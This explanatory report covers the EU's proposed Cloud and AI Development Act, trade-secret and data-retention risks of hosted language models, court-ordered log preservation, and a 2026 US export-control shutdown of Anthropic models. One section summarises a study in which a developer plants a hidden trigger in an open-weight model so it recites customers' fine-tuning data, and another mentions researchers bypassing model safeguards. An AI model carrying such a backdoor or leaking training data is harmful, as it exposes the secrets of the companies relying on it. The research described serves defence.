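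At level 2, a provider under foreign control has to show that it has "prevented" foreign access to customer data and foreign interruption of the service. It must also be able to disregard foreign sanctions that EU or national law doesn't recognise. The Irish subsidiary would find this difficult because it has a US parent and has to decrypt the records. It fails on a strict reading, but might pass on a looser one with separate administration systems, EU-based staff and a promise to fight American orders in court. The auditor, whom the provider chooses and pays, would judge this first. The German or Irish authority, depending on where the provider has its main establishment, would then review the auditor's judgement, and other member states could object.

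The German company avoids this problem, but at level 2 it still needs a complete list of its software components, source code audits of the security-relevant ones from foreign manufacturers, and a plan for replacing them. An American chip maker may not want to show its source code. It is also unclear whether a model's weights count as software, because the annexes use an EU definition that refers to computer code, and weights are numbers.

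Level 3 would normally exclude the US-controlled bidder, with an exception for countries the Commission has recognised as safe. The United States looks like a poor candidate because a recognised country must not be able to force a provider to cut off service or apply sanctions that EU law doesn't accept. The German company would qualify only if its subcontractors did too, so it couldn't forward difficult questions to a US model. It also couldn't let an Indian engineer who lives in Berlin work on the service.

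The auditor would also trace the German company's owners and look for board seats, vetoes and other sources of influence. The test is whether a foreign investor has decisive influence, and there is no fixed cap on shareholdings. An American fund with 30% of the shares and no special rights might therefore be acceptable at level 3, although it would not be under SecNumCloud.

At level 4, the company must show that no foreign firm controls the design, maintenance or further development of its software. If weights count as software, an American or Chinese open-weight model could be disqualified even if it runs on German servers. None of the four levels covers hardware, so either bidder could use American chips.

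The hospital could depart from its assigned level if no recognised service met its needs, if a similar tender in the previous year had failed, or if the cost of compliance was disproportionate. The Belgian law firm Eubelius notes in *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* that the proposal does not define when a cost is disproportionate. The Commission's proposed Industrial Accelerator Act, by contrast, presumes that a price difference above 25% is disproportionate. Eubelius expects losing bidders to challenge hospitals and other buyers that use the exception.

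The hospital could also buy servers and run an open-weight model itself. It would then probably not be buying a cloud service, so the four levels would not apply.

### Points for European technology and open source

The assurance levels determine who may bid. For innovative cloud services and AI systems, public buyers would also have to award points for "Union added value". The points would go to bidders that use technology developed in the EU, strengthen European supply chains or deliver the service on European-made hardware. They must not be "decisive", and the preamble suggests a maximum of 15 out of 120.

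Eubelius observes that any points can decide a close contest. Suppose the US-controlled bidder earns 90 of the 105 ordinary points and the German one earns 82. If they receive 3 and 13 points for added value, the German company wins by 95 to 93. Ownership doesn't determine these added-value points, though. A US company with a research laboratory in Paris could earn some of them, and Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, suggests that the criterion might encourage global companies to do more of their work in Europe.

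The open-source provisions are weaker than their heading, "open source first", suggests. Member states would have to encourage public bodies to use open standards and open-source components, taking security, cost and function into account. A public body that chooses to publish its software would have to list it in a catalogue connected to a central EU one. The text does not make publication itself mandatory, although Inside Global Tech describes it that way. The provisions would not bind private companies or benefit open-weight models that don't count as open source.

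### How the act could reach private companies

Article 31 of the proposal deals with private buyers. It refers to entities in Annex I of NIS2 that are not public bodies, including medium-sized energy or health companies that NIS2 classes only as "important". Lawyers often summarise the article as covering "essential entities", which leaves these companies out.

These companies may carry out the same kind of risk assessment as a member state, but the article would impose no duty on them at first. A private hospital, for example, could decide that it needs level 3 and put this in its tender, or it could do nothing.

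The Commission could later require private companies in highly critical sectors to assess their cloud services and take specified measures against the risks. It would do this through a delegated act, a supplementary law that needs no new vote by Parliament and the Council. The Commission could adopt the act after consulting the member states if it concluded that specific circumstances justified it. Either Parliament or the Council could block the act by objecting within two months, or within five if it asked for more time. The proposal does not list the measures the act could require, and Article 31 does not rule out an obligation to buy cloud services at a certain level. A company might challenge such an obligation in court, since the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature.

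The machine builder would remain outside Article 31 because machinery is in Annex II, but it could still be affected. In the preamble, the Commission says it expects private companies in regulated industries to copy public requirements. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* notes that a provider would not need a recognised level to operate in the EU, but might need one commercially. An electricity company that adopted level 3 could require the machine builder by contract to do the same with the drawings of its turbines, even though the law would not require it.

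### Discriminatory or too weak?

EPRS reports that some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, worry about market access and consider the proposal discriminatory. Euronews' *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act gets mixed reception* (2026) calls the proposal "intrusive market engineering". The charge of discrimination has some force, because a provider with excellent security could lose a level 3 contract solely because of who controls it.

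The Commission replies that the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement allows restrictions necessary to protect public order. It adds that most public services would not need the highest levels, and foreign-controlled providers could compete for those services. This defends the ownership test fairly well, since a provider's owner affects which governments can give it orders.

The points for added value are harder to defend in this way. If an American company operates a server, making it in Europe does little to keep patients' records from a US court. The same trade agreement also generally forbids public buyers to consider conditions that encourage local development, and these points look rather like such a condition.

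Zuzanna Warso of Open Future, a European think tank, and Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam make the opposite complaint in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026). They argue that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it. They estimate that about 70% of public sector activities would stay at level 1, where US-controlled providers could continue much as before. They also expect level 2 to leave room for the hyperscalers' sovereign clouds.

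The Commission answers that protection should be proportionate, since a town's tourism campaign doesn't need the same protection as its police files and stricter rules everywhere would cost more. That justifies a low minimum, but Warso and Irion fear that the act would also create a maximum. The article on purchasing assigns level 1 to bodies without a public order role and doesn't say whether they may require more. The Commission's explanatory text calls this level a minimum, so the legislature could remove the doubt by adding the words "at least" to the article.

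Warso and Irion also object to leaving hardware out of the assessment, since software and hardware dependencies are closely connected. The Commission deals with chips and supply chain security in separate proposals. Including hardware now could leave public bodies with hardly any AI service to buy, because Europe has no real substitute for the leading American AI chips. That is a good reason to allow services that use foreign chips, but a weaker reason to leave hardware out altogether, because an auditor could record the dependence without failing the provider.

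The training-data problem that Warso and Irion raise is easier to fix. From level 2 upwards, the criteria forbid foreign companies to train AI on data "generated by using" the service, but this wording may not cover the patient records a hospital uploads. A separate, broader list of evidence for auditors includes contract clauses that limit the provider to delivering the service, but the list is only indicative. Warso and Irion want to ban all providers, including European ones, from training on any customer data unless the public body explicitly agrees.

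## Company secrets and ownership of what the model learns

The training ban that Warso and Irion propose would not cover private companies, which have to get that protection by contract. The large providers' business terms already offer it. But even under those terms, a provider can keep a company's secret in its logs, let an employee read it or hand it to an opponent in a lawsuit, and a model fine-tuned on company documents may repeat them to someone who shouldn't see them.

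Suppose the machine builder's most valuable secret is a bearing preload, the force that holds a spindle's bearings in place. The value the company uses lets its spindles run faster than anyone else's, and an engineer types that value into the assistant.

### Training on customers' text

Training can expose the preload only if the provider puts the engineer's text into its training data and the model memorises it. A competitor must then ask a question that draws the number out and recognise it as genuine. Models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so they will probably not memorise a number from a single prompt. They are more likely to memorise a work instruction that 200 engineers paste in every week.

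The provider's promise not to train on customers' data breaks this chain at the start. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, agrees in its *Commercial Terms of Service* not to train on business customers' inputs or outputs. OpenAI made a similar promise in its May 2025 services agreement. An administrator can still waive this protection at Anthropic by opting in to Development Partner Mode, a setting described in the *Service Specific Terms* that lets the company train on whatever the customer submits. Both providers may also use customers' feedback freely, so an engineer who corrects a wrong answer in a feedback form should leave out the preload.

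Consumer accounts are riskier because a machine builder has no contract with the provider and no control over the settings when one of its engineers uses a private account at home. In 2025 Anthropic asked consumers to choose whether it could train on their chats. It keeps new chats for five years if they agree and 30 days if they don't, AiNews reported.

The table compares the four providers' standard terms as of late 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic, and as of 2025 for Google and the French provider Mistral.

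| Provider | Training on business content | Usual storage of prompts and answers | Zero retention | Consumer accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days in abuse logs, longer with some features | With OpenAI's approval, for some features | Training unless the user opts out |
| Anthropic | Only if the customer opts in | At least 30 days for its most capable models | By agreement for older models, temporarily for some newer ones | The user chooses |
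| Google (Gemini through Google Cloud) | Only with the customer's permission | A cache of up to 24 hours, plus possible logging of suspicious prompts | Possible if the customer turns off the cache, is exempt from logging and avoids certain features | Training and human review unless the user changes the settings |
| Mistral | Not by default on paid business plans | 30 days for its API | On request, for its API | Training unless the user opts out |

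### Logs, reviewers and the newest models

A log harms the machine builder only if the preload reaches someone who shouldn't see it, such as a hacker, a dishonest employee or an opposing lawyer. Zero retention removes the provider's copy, and with it most opportunities for staff to read the text. But OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse, whatever the customer's settings. Also, if the engineers connect ChatGPT to another company's application, that company handles the data under its own terms, and OpenAI accepts no responsibility under its *Service terms* for what happens to the data there.

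In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models. It released Claude Fable 5 with a policy of keeping prompts and answers for at least 30 days. It said that sophisticated attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so software that checks each request separately and then discards it will miss them. A clause in its terms overrode any zero-retention promise a customer already had, but only for these models, so customers could keep the promise by staying with an older one.

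Banks, hospitals and law firms objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement, and even Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models it covered, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). On 19 August OpenAI announced that it would use Private Safety Processing to keep zero retention for its frontier models. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's requirement. About two weeks later Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

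Both systems can leave the stored text with the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how the customer keeps recent prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches them for patterns of misuse and sends any warnings to the customer's staff. No Anthropic employee has to read the text. With OpenAI's system, OpenAI also receives a signal giving the type and severity of the suspected misuse (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026).

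This protects the machine builder better, since a thief who broke into the provider's log storage would not find the preload there. But Anthropic's examples of customer storage are Amazon, Microsoft and Google accounts, so the text may still be stored with a US-controlled provider.

Providers can also withdraw zero retention. While Anthropic introduces its new system, it lets eligible customers use its Fable models without retention, but it reserves the right in *Covered Models* to change or withdraw this arrangement. If OpenAI withdraws zero retention from a customer, it normally keeps the text in encrypted logs that its staff may not review unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse, it may instead keep whatever its classifiers flag and let staff read it.

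### When The New York Times asked for the logs

A private lawsuit can lead a court to override a company's retention policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for training models on its articles, and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that the chatbot reproduced those articles. On 13 May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

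The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and the API for customers without zero retention, including chats that users had deleted. ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with zero retention were exempt, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). If the machine builder had built its assistant on OpenAI's ordinary API that summer, OpenAI would have had to keep the builder's prompts indefinitely instead of deleting them after 30 days. The same was true even for a small firm paying for the Team plan.

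OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October it still held some data from April to September under restricted access, but it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

The logs that OpenAI later had to disclose were mostly older. The publishers obtained an order for 20 million consumer conversations, which OpenAI had picked at random from those held between December 2022 and November 2024. The sample excluded business and API customers' conversations, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). OpenAI objected in court (OpenAI, 2025), but a district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026 (National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). In March, Judge Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter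 against reproducing protected texts (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

The parties still disagree about what OpenAI has handed over. The publishers say it redacted the 20 million conversations so heavily that the court called them unusable. They also say it already had a separate collection of about 78 million anonymised chats (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). On 9 July they asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence (Ray, 2026, *NY Times and Other Publishers Accuse OpenAI of Obstructing Evidence, Seek Sanctions*). In early November, a ruling was still pending on whether the court could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

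An engineer who typed the preload into a private ChatGPT account in 2023 might therefore have put it into the sample. OpenAI removes names, passwords and other sensitive information from the conversations, but software may not recognise a bearing preload as a secret. Only the publishers' outside lawyers and their technical consultants are allowed to see the conversations, and they have to keep them confidential. For the secret to reach a competitor and do real harm, that chat would have to leak or be quoted in a public court filing.

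### Can using a model forfeit a trade secret?

The machine builder doesn't need to register its preload to protect it. Under the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions:

- People who normally deal with this kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person lawfully in control of it has taken "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret.

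The third condition usually matters in disputes that don't involve the model provider. Suppose a designer leaves for a competitor and takes the preload figure along. The machine builder sues, and the competitor's lawyers argue that the figure was never a trade secret because the machine builder let its staff paste it into a chatbot. If the court agrees, the machine builder loses its trade secret claim against both the designer and the competitor.

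The directive doesn't require perfect secrecy. Companies have long shared secrets with suppliers, lawyers and email hosts. In 2020 the Higher Regional Court of Stuttgart described a minimum standard that allows this, under which a company should entrust a secret only to people who may need it for their work and are bound to keep it confidential. A business contract with a model provider can meet this standard. Anthropic's terms, for example, treat everything the customer submits as confidential and limit access to people who need it and have agreed to keep it secret.

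A company with a business contract will therefore probably keep legal protection for its secrets, provided it also controls who can see the preload internally. The competitor's lawyers might argue that choosing a US-controlled provider was itself unreasonable because such a provider can face government demands. This argument looks weak while so much of European industry uses the same providers, though it would be stronger against a defence supplier.

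A trade secret claim is harder to defend when employees use consumer accounts. If the company knows that its engineers paste designs into private accounts that allow training, and does nothing for a year, a judge could reasonably find that it didn't take its secret seriously. One engineer who breaks a clear rule is less of a problem, because the test concerns the company's precautions. A secret design value, such as a preload, also doesn't become generally known just because it passes through a provider's server.

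Unpatented inventions need similar care. An invention must be new to receive a European patent, and disclosing it to even one outsider with no duty of confidentiality can destroy its novelty. Sharing it with a provider that has such a duty normally doesn't make it public.

The machine builder may also hold other companies' secrets. Terms.Law, a legal commentary site, warns that some non-disclosure agreements forbid passing information to any outside processor without consent. If a turbine maker's agreement with the machine builder has such a clause, the builder breaks it by uploading the turbine maker's drawings without consent, even if the provider never trains on them, logs them or shows them to anyone.

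### What a fine-tuned model can repeat

If the machine builder fine-tunes a model on its test reports, the model may learn the preload. Someone who is allowed to use the model but not to read the reports could then get the secret by asking a question that leads the model to complete the sentence containing it. The provider's promise not to train on customer data doesn't prevent this, because the company asked for this training.

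In *Assessing and Mitigating Data Memorization Risks in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025) fine-tuned models from the GPT-2, Phi-3 and Gemma-2 families on text that repeated sensitive information, then measured how often the models leaked it. The leakage rate rose from 0–5% before fine-tuning to 60–75% afterwards. When they removed near-duplicates from the training data, added randomness to the models' answers and filtered out suspicious ones, the rate fell to zero and the models kept about 95% of their usefulness.

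The test used fairly small models and deliberately repeated the secrets, so a report that appears once in a large archive should be much safer. But engineering archives contain a lot of repetition, and the preload might appear in 40 revisions of the same drawing. Removing near-duplicates before training would be an easy precaution.

The training method also affects how much a model memorises. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy and colleagues (2025) trained several Llama models to answer medical questions and planted passages from clinical records in the training data. They mainly studied federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. In that setting, LoRA reduced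 memorisation by up to a factor of ten compared with training all the weights. It also reduced memorisation in ordinary training.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2025) shows that a dishonest developer could extract the data a customer uses to fine-tune an open-weight model. Companies often choose such models to protect their secrets. The researchers first trained a hidden response into each model, so that a special instruction would make it recite questions from its training data. They then fine-tuned the model on new data, as an unsuspecting customer would, and gave it the instruction. In tests on four models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, they recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 training questions word for word in realistic conditions, and up to 94.9% in ideal conditions.

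The experiment shows that such an attack is possible, but not that any published model contains one. The dishonest developer must also be able to send prompts to the finished model. That would be difficult if only the machine builder's employees could reach the model, and easy if the company also used it for a public chatbot on its website. The simplest precaution is to keep secrets out of the weights and let the assistant retrieve them from a database with access rights.

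### Who owns what, and what can move

Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, the customer keeps its rights in what it submits and owns the answers. But the providers can transfer only rights that exist, and copyright in the EU generally requires a human author's creative choices. A machine builder may therefore have no copyright in a maintenance manual that the model wrote by itself, though it could still protect the contents as a trade secret. If another customer gets a similar answer, OpenAI's terms give the machine builder no claim to it.

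Prompts and answers are easy to move to another provider because they are text. A company leaving OpenAI has to export them before OpenAI deletes them, which it normally does within 30 days after the contract ends. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* lets the customer ask for its data to be returned instead. Vectors are harder to move because each embedding model produces its own kind, so a company that changes embedding models has to convert its whole archive into vectors again.

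Fine-tuned weights are the hardest to move. OpenAI promises business customers that custom models are "yours alone to use", and according to the wording ConductAtlas records, it doesn't share them with other customers or use them to train other models. This gives the machine builder exclusive use but not ownership. Customers can't download the weights of models they fine-tune on OpenAI's service, and their right to use the models ends with the contract. Anthropic's terms treat the training examples as the customer's content but don't give the customer ownership of the resulting model. The machine builder can take its examples elsewhere and pay to train another model.

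A company that plans to leave its AI provider should be careful about adding the old model's answers to the examples it uses to train a replacement. OpenAI generally forbids customers to use outputs to develop competing AI models, and Anthropic forbids them to use its services to train such models. A small model that only searches a machine builder's archive hardly competes with ChatGPT, but the provider might disagree if it replaces a paid subscription. The company could ask for written permission or have its engineers write the examples.

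A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own machines has the resulting file. The original model's licence still applies, and a LoRA adapter works only with the model it was made for, but the company can move the adapter and the model to another host. The file may contain secrets, so it needs the same protection as the company's drawings. In November 2025, a Munich court similarly held that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models counted as copies under copyright law.

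Usage data, such as how often and when engineers use the assistant, usually stay with the provider because the ownership clauses cover only inputs and outputs. A competitor might learn something from a sudden rise in questions from the spindle department, but far less than from the questions themselves.

The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to help customers switch to another provider and to let them export their inputs, outputs and related usage data, except material that would reveal the provider's trade secrets. From 12 January 2027, providers generally can't charge for this. If a hosted model counts as a cloud service under the act, the machine builder could demand its prompts, answers and some usage records. Its claim to fine-tuned weights would be weaker, because the provider could argue that they reveal how its own model works.

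### Are contracts enough?

The argument for self-hosting is that a provider can't leak data it never received. The counterargument is that contracts already forbid providers from training on customer data or disclosing it carelessly, and that a provider that broke this promise to thousands of companies would ruin its business. This is convincing about training, because providers would be risking their business for data that is worth little to them.

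Compensation under a provider's contract may fall far short of the loss from a leak. Suppose the machine builder pays a provider €300,000 a year, and a careless employee of the provider leaks the preload, costing the machine builder €10 million in sales. Anthropic's standard terms exclude lost profits and limit its liability to the previous 12 months' fees. OpenAI's 2025 agreement allows claims for lost profits after a breach of confidentiality, but caps the total at 12 months' payments unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. Under either contract, the machine builder would recover at most €300,000. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher limit, and the law may override the cap in serious cases.

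Contracts can also change. Anthropic may update its standard terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively, and its retention rule for Fable 5 showed that a zero-retention promise can quickly stop covering the best models. Customers successfully protested that rule, which suggests they can resist such changes, but the protest came from some of the largest US banks. A machine builder with 5,000 employees would have had less influence on its own.

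Self-hosting removes the provider's logs, reviewers and changing terms. It doesn't protect against an engineer using a private ChatGPT account, a fine-tuned model repeating its training data or a court order addressed to the machine builder. For most of the archive, a business contract with zero retention and proper access rights should be enough. The preload is a better candidate for self-hosting, because no damages the provider would pay could make up for a leak. The turbine maker's drawings may also have to stay on the company's own servers unless the turbine maker agrees otherwise.

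## The risk that a foreign government cuts off access

Even a contract that protects the machine builder's secrets can't keep a model running if the provider's government orders the provider to stop. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models, and every user in the world lost access to them within hours. This was the first time a government had done this to an AI model on general sale.

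### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, who used it to find and fix security flaws in software.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It immediately needed a licence to give either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both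 models off for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. The administration later said it feared hostile actors could get around the models' safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Amazon researchers had found a way past some of those safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive reportedly raised this with senior officials, who were also worried about unauthorised Chinese access (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

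Anthropic called the order disproportionate. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent legal process. It argued that the weakness was narrow and that other models on the market could already do the same things. It also said that hardly anyone could release a new model if the government applied this standard to every company.

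Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use the models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. But DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so a quarrel with one company probably isn't the full explanation.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and agencies. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and promised the government earlier access to future models. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and soon afterwards at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The new filter also stops harmless programming requests more often, and passes them to an older model.

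Mythos 5 stayed restricted, as it had been from the start. In late August Anthropic let companies on its Enterprise plan use the model to scan their own code for security flaws, but they still couldn't prompt it directly (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)).

### Why a European data centre made no difference

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had offered Fable 5 from its Stockholm data centres since launch day. Shortly before 3:30 on Saturday morning German time, about four hours after Lutnick's letter arrived, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions" (Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026)). If the machine builder had used the model from Stockholm, it would have lost access at the same time as customers in Virginia.

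An export control binds the company that supplies the product, so the location of the servers made no difference, as with a US warrant. Anthropic is a US company, and AWS could offer its model only with Anthropic's permission. Encryption can limit what investigators learn from a warrant, but it doesn't stop a supplier from cutting off access.

Several American lawyers doubt that the order was lawful. Commerce issued it as a letter that imposes a licence requirement on one company, immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters before to stop particular chip sales to China. But customers who prompt Fable 5 receive only an answer, not the model itself, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill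 to extend those rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's legal theory plausible but thinks it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export.

These doubts did little to help customers. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later. Anthropic thought the order was wrong but obeyed it the same evening. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. That promise is useful, but it would help customers in the first days only if a judge quickly put the order on hold.

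### Deemed exports and foreign staff

The order also applied inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". The law treats a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person on US soil as having exported it to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Foreign persons include companies incorporated outside the United States, but not US citizens or green card holders.

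If Anthropic had found a way to keep Fable 5 running for Americans, a German engineer on a work visa in the machine builder's Ohio sales office would have lost access while an American colleague kept it. The office would also have had to check its other software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a foreign employee can use a controlled model indirectly, through a sales platform or programming tool that sends requests to it in the background. The provider can't easily check for this, because a company's programs often share one set of login details.

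The letter also covered "deemed re-exports", in which a company outside the United States passes controlled technology to someone from a third country. If the US government had issued licences for Germans but not for Indians, the machine builder might have had to stop its Indian engineers in Germany from using the assistant, which could have broken anti-discrimination law.

Such an order can also cut off an AI company's own staff, since many AI researchers are foreign nationals. This one barred those at Anthropic from the models they were developing. Rozenshtein notes that this could have shut out some of the people needed to fix the security problem. It also gave both sides a strong reason to settle quickly.

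### The Microsoft disputes of 2025

US sanctions on a named person or company generally bar American companies from providing services to them. In February 2025 the US government sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account.

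Many Europeans concluded that Microsoft had cut off the court. Microsoft says it never stopped or suspended its services to the court and was in contact with it throughout the process that led to the disconnection of Khan, the sanctioned official. This account leaves open who disconnected him, but it is consistent with the court's continued use of Microsoft's software. Later that year the court decided to replace that software with openDesk, an open-source office package from Germany.

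The other dispute began on 18 July 2025, when the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. A few days later, Nayara's employees lost access to their Microsoft email and chat. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of the EU sanctions although neither US nor Indian law required it to. Microsoft restored the services within about a week and said it was talking with the EU about keeping them running.

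Nayara's case shows that measures by governments other than that of the United States can also interrupt a service, and that a cautious provider may suspend service before anyone has established that it must. Few machine builders will ever appear on a sanctions list, though, and a company can estimate its risk of being sanctioned from its owners and customers. The June order was different because it applied to a product, so a company could lose access without having done anything to attract attention.

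### Reactions in Europe

Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, published an analysis titled *Dependence Day?* (2026). It argues that the US government now treats language models as strategic assets, much as it treats advanced chips, and wants to stop Chinese developers from copying them by training on their answers. The Council says that hosting an American service in France might give France some leverage in negotiations but would not prevent the US government from switching it off. It advises every organisation to keep an up-to-date assessment of this risk, and urges European governments to buy more European technology and support their own frontier research.

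The Council is less alarmed about older kinds of software, and considers a large or lasting cut-off of office programs and cloud hosting unlikely. It cites Adobe as a precedent, saying the company suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 because of US sanctions. Adobe announced the suspension, but obtained a US licence before the end of the month and kept most of its services going. The Council's other, stronger example is Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who has been under US sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services.

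European politicians reacted more sharply. Gabriel Attal, a candidate for the French presidency, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, instead said Europe was "better off without these models" because of their security risks.

Business leaders mostly talked about planning for a cut-off. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty and is chief technology officer of Accenture, said that almost nobody had taken the possibility of a US cut-off seriously (Birchall, 2026, *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*). But Warner thinks complete independence would cost far too much, and recommends reducing the most critical dependencies while alternatives mature. Arno Schäfer, who heads the Finnish cloud company UpCloud, called digital sovereignty a question of business continuity. That seems right,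 though Schäfer has an interest in saying it because UpCloud sells an alternative to the American clouds.

### How much is protection worth?

The June cut-off was a mild test. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models all stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, which already answered the requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also still available, and AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) judged its capabilities comparable to Fable 5's. An assistant that searches old test reports, for example, would have worked about as well with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

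A company can estimate how likely a cut-off is and what it would cost, as it would for a fire or a long power failure. Suppose the machine builder's engineers would waste €20,000 of time each working day without their assistant. The June cut-off covered 12 working days in Germany, so a company with no substitute would have lost €240,000. If this happens once in 20 years, the average loss is €12,000 a year. That would pay for keeping a second model ready and testing it occasionally, but not for the salary of even one engineer to run a model in-house.

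Nobody knows the true probability, because commercial language models have a short history with only one such event. If the machine builder expected a cut-off every two years, the average loss would rise to €120,000 a year and self-hosting would look more sensible. A longer cut-off would also cost more per day, because the company would start to lose orders and miss deadlines.

There are good reasons to expect cut-offs to remain rare and short. American providers earn a lot of money in Europe, and Rozenshtein observes that a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the whole US AI industry. But the US government has now seen that an order to cut off access works within hours, and the law firm blogger Burnside expects another such order "when, not if". Companies are also building AI into more of their daily work, so another 18-day cut-off would do more damage in 2028.

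The best argument for preparing is that basic preparation takes little work. Burnside advises companies to list the tasks that depend on a particular model, confirm that a comparable one exists, and build their software so that they can replace the model without redoing the rest. The machine builder could test a substitute much as a bank might under DORA, by running 200 typical questions with known answers through it twice a year. It should also check whether its software switches to the newest model automatically. If so, an order against a three-day-old model could stop an assistant that had worked well with the previous one.

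The machine builder also needs a substitute for the embedding model, which is easier to overlook. If a provider withdraws it, the assistant can't search the archive until the company has converted the whole archive into new vectors with another model. Embedding models are usually small, so the company could avoid this by running an open-weight one on its own server, even if it rents the language model.

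A company should choose a backup model that would still be available under the order it is preparing for. Opus 4.8 was enough in June, but it would not help if an order covered everything Anthropic sells, and GPT-5.5 would not help if an order covered all advanced US models. In the latter case, the company would need a European provider or an open-weight model. It could use an American model every day and keep the backup in reserve. This is much cheaper than leaving American providers altogether, and the company can keep using the best models in the meantime.

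The case for spending more is stronger for tasks that ordinary models can't do. AI Frontiers argues that defenders need the most capable models to find security flaws before attackers do, and notes that the EU got access to an earlier Mythos model about two months after a group of American organisations did. If an electricity company has no access to such a model, a foreign attacker could find a flaw in its control systems before the company does. But no European or open-weight model offered the same capability in June, so the company could not have solved this by changing providers.

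### What downloaded weights protect

If the machine builder had an open-weight model on its own server, an order like Lutnick's would not have stopped the company from using it, because the model runs without a connection to its developer. The developer's government could forbid further downloads, but it couldn't delete the existing copy. That copy would also keep working if the developer went bankrupt or lost interest in the model.

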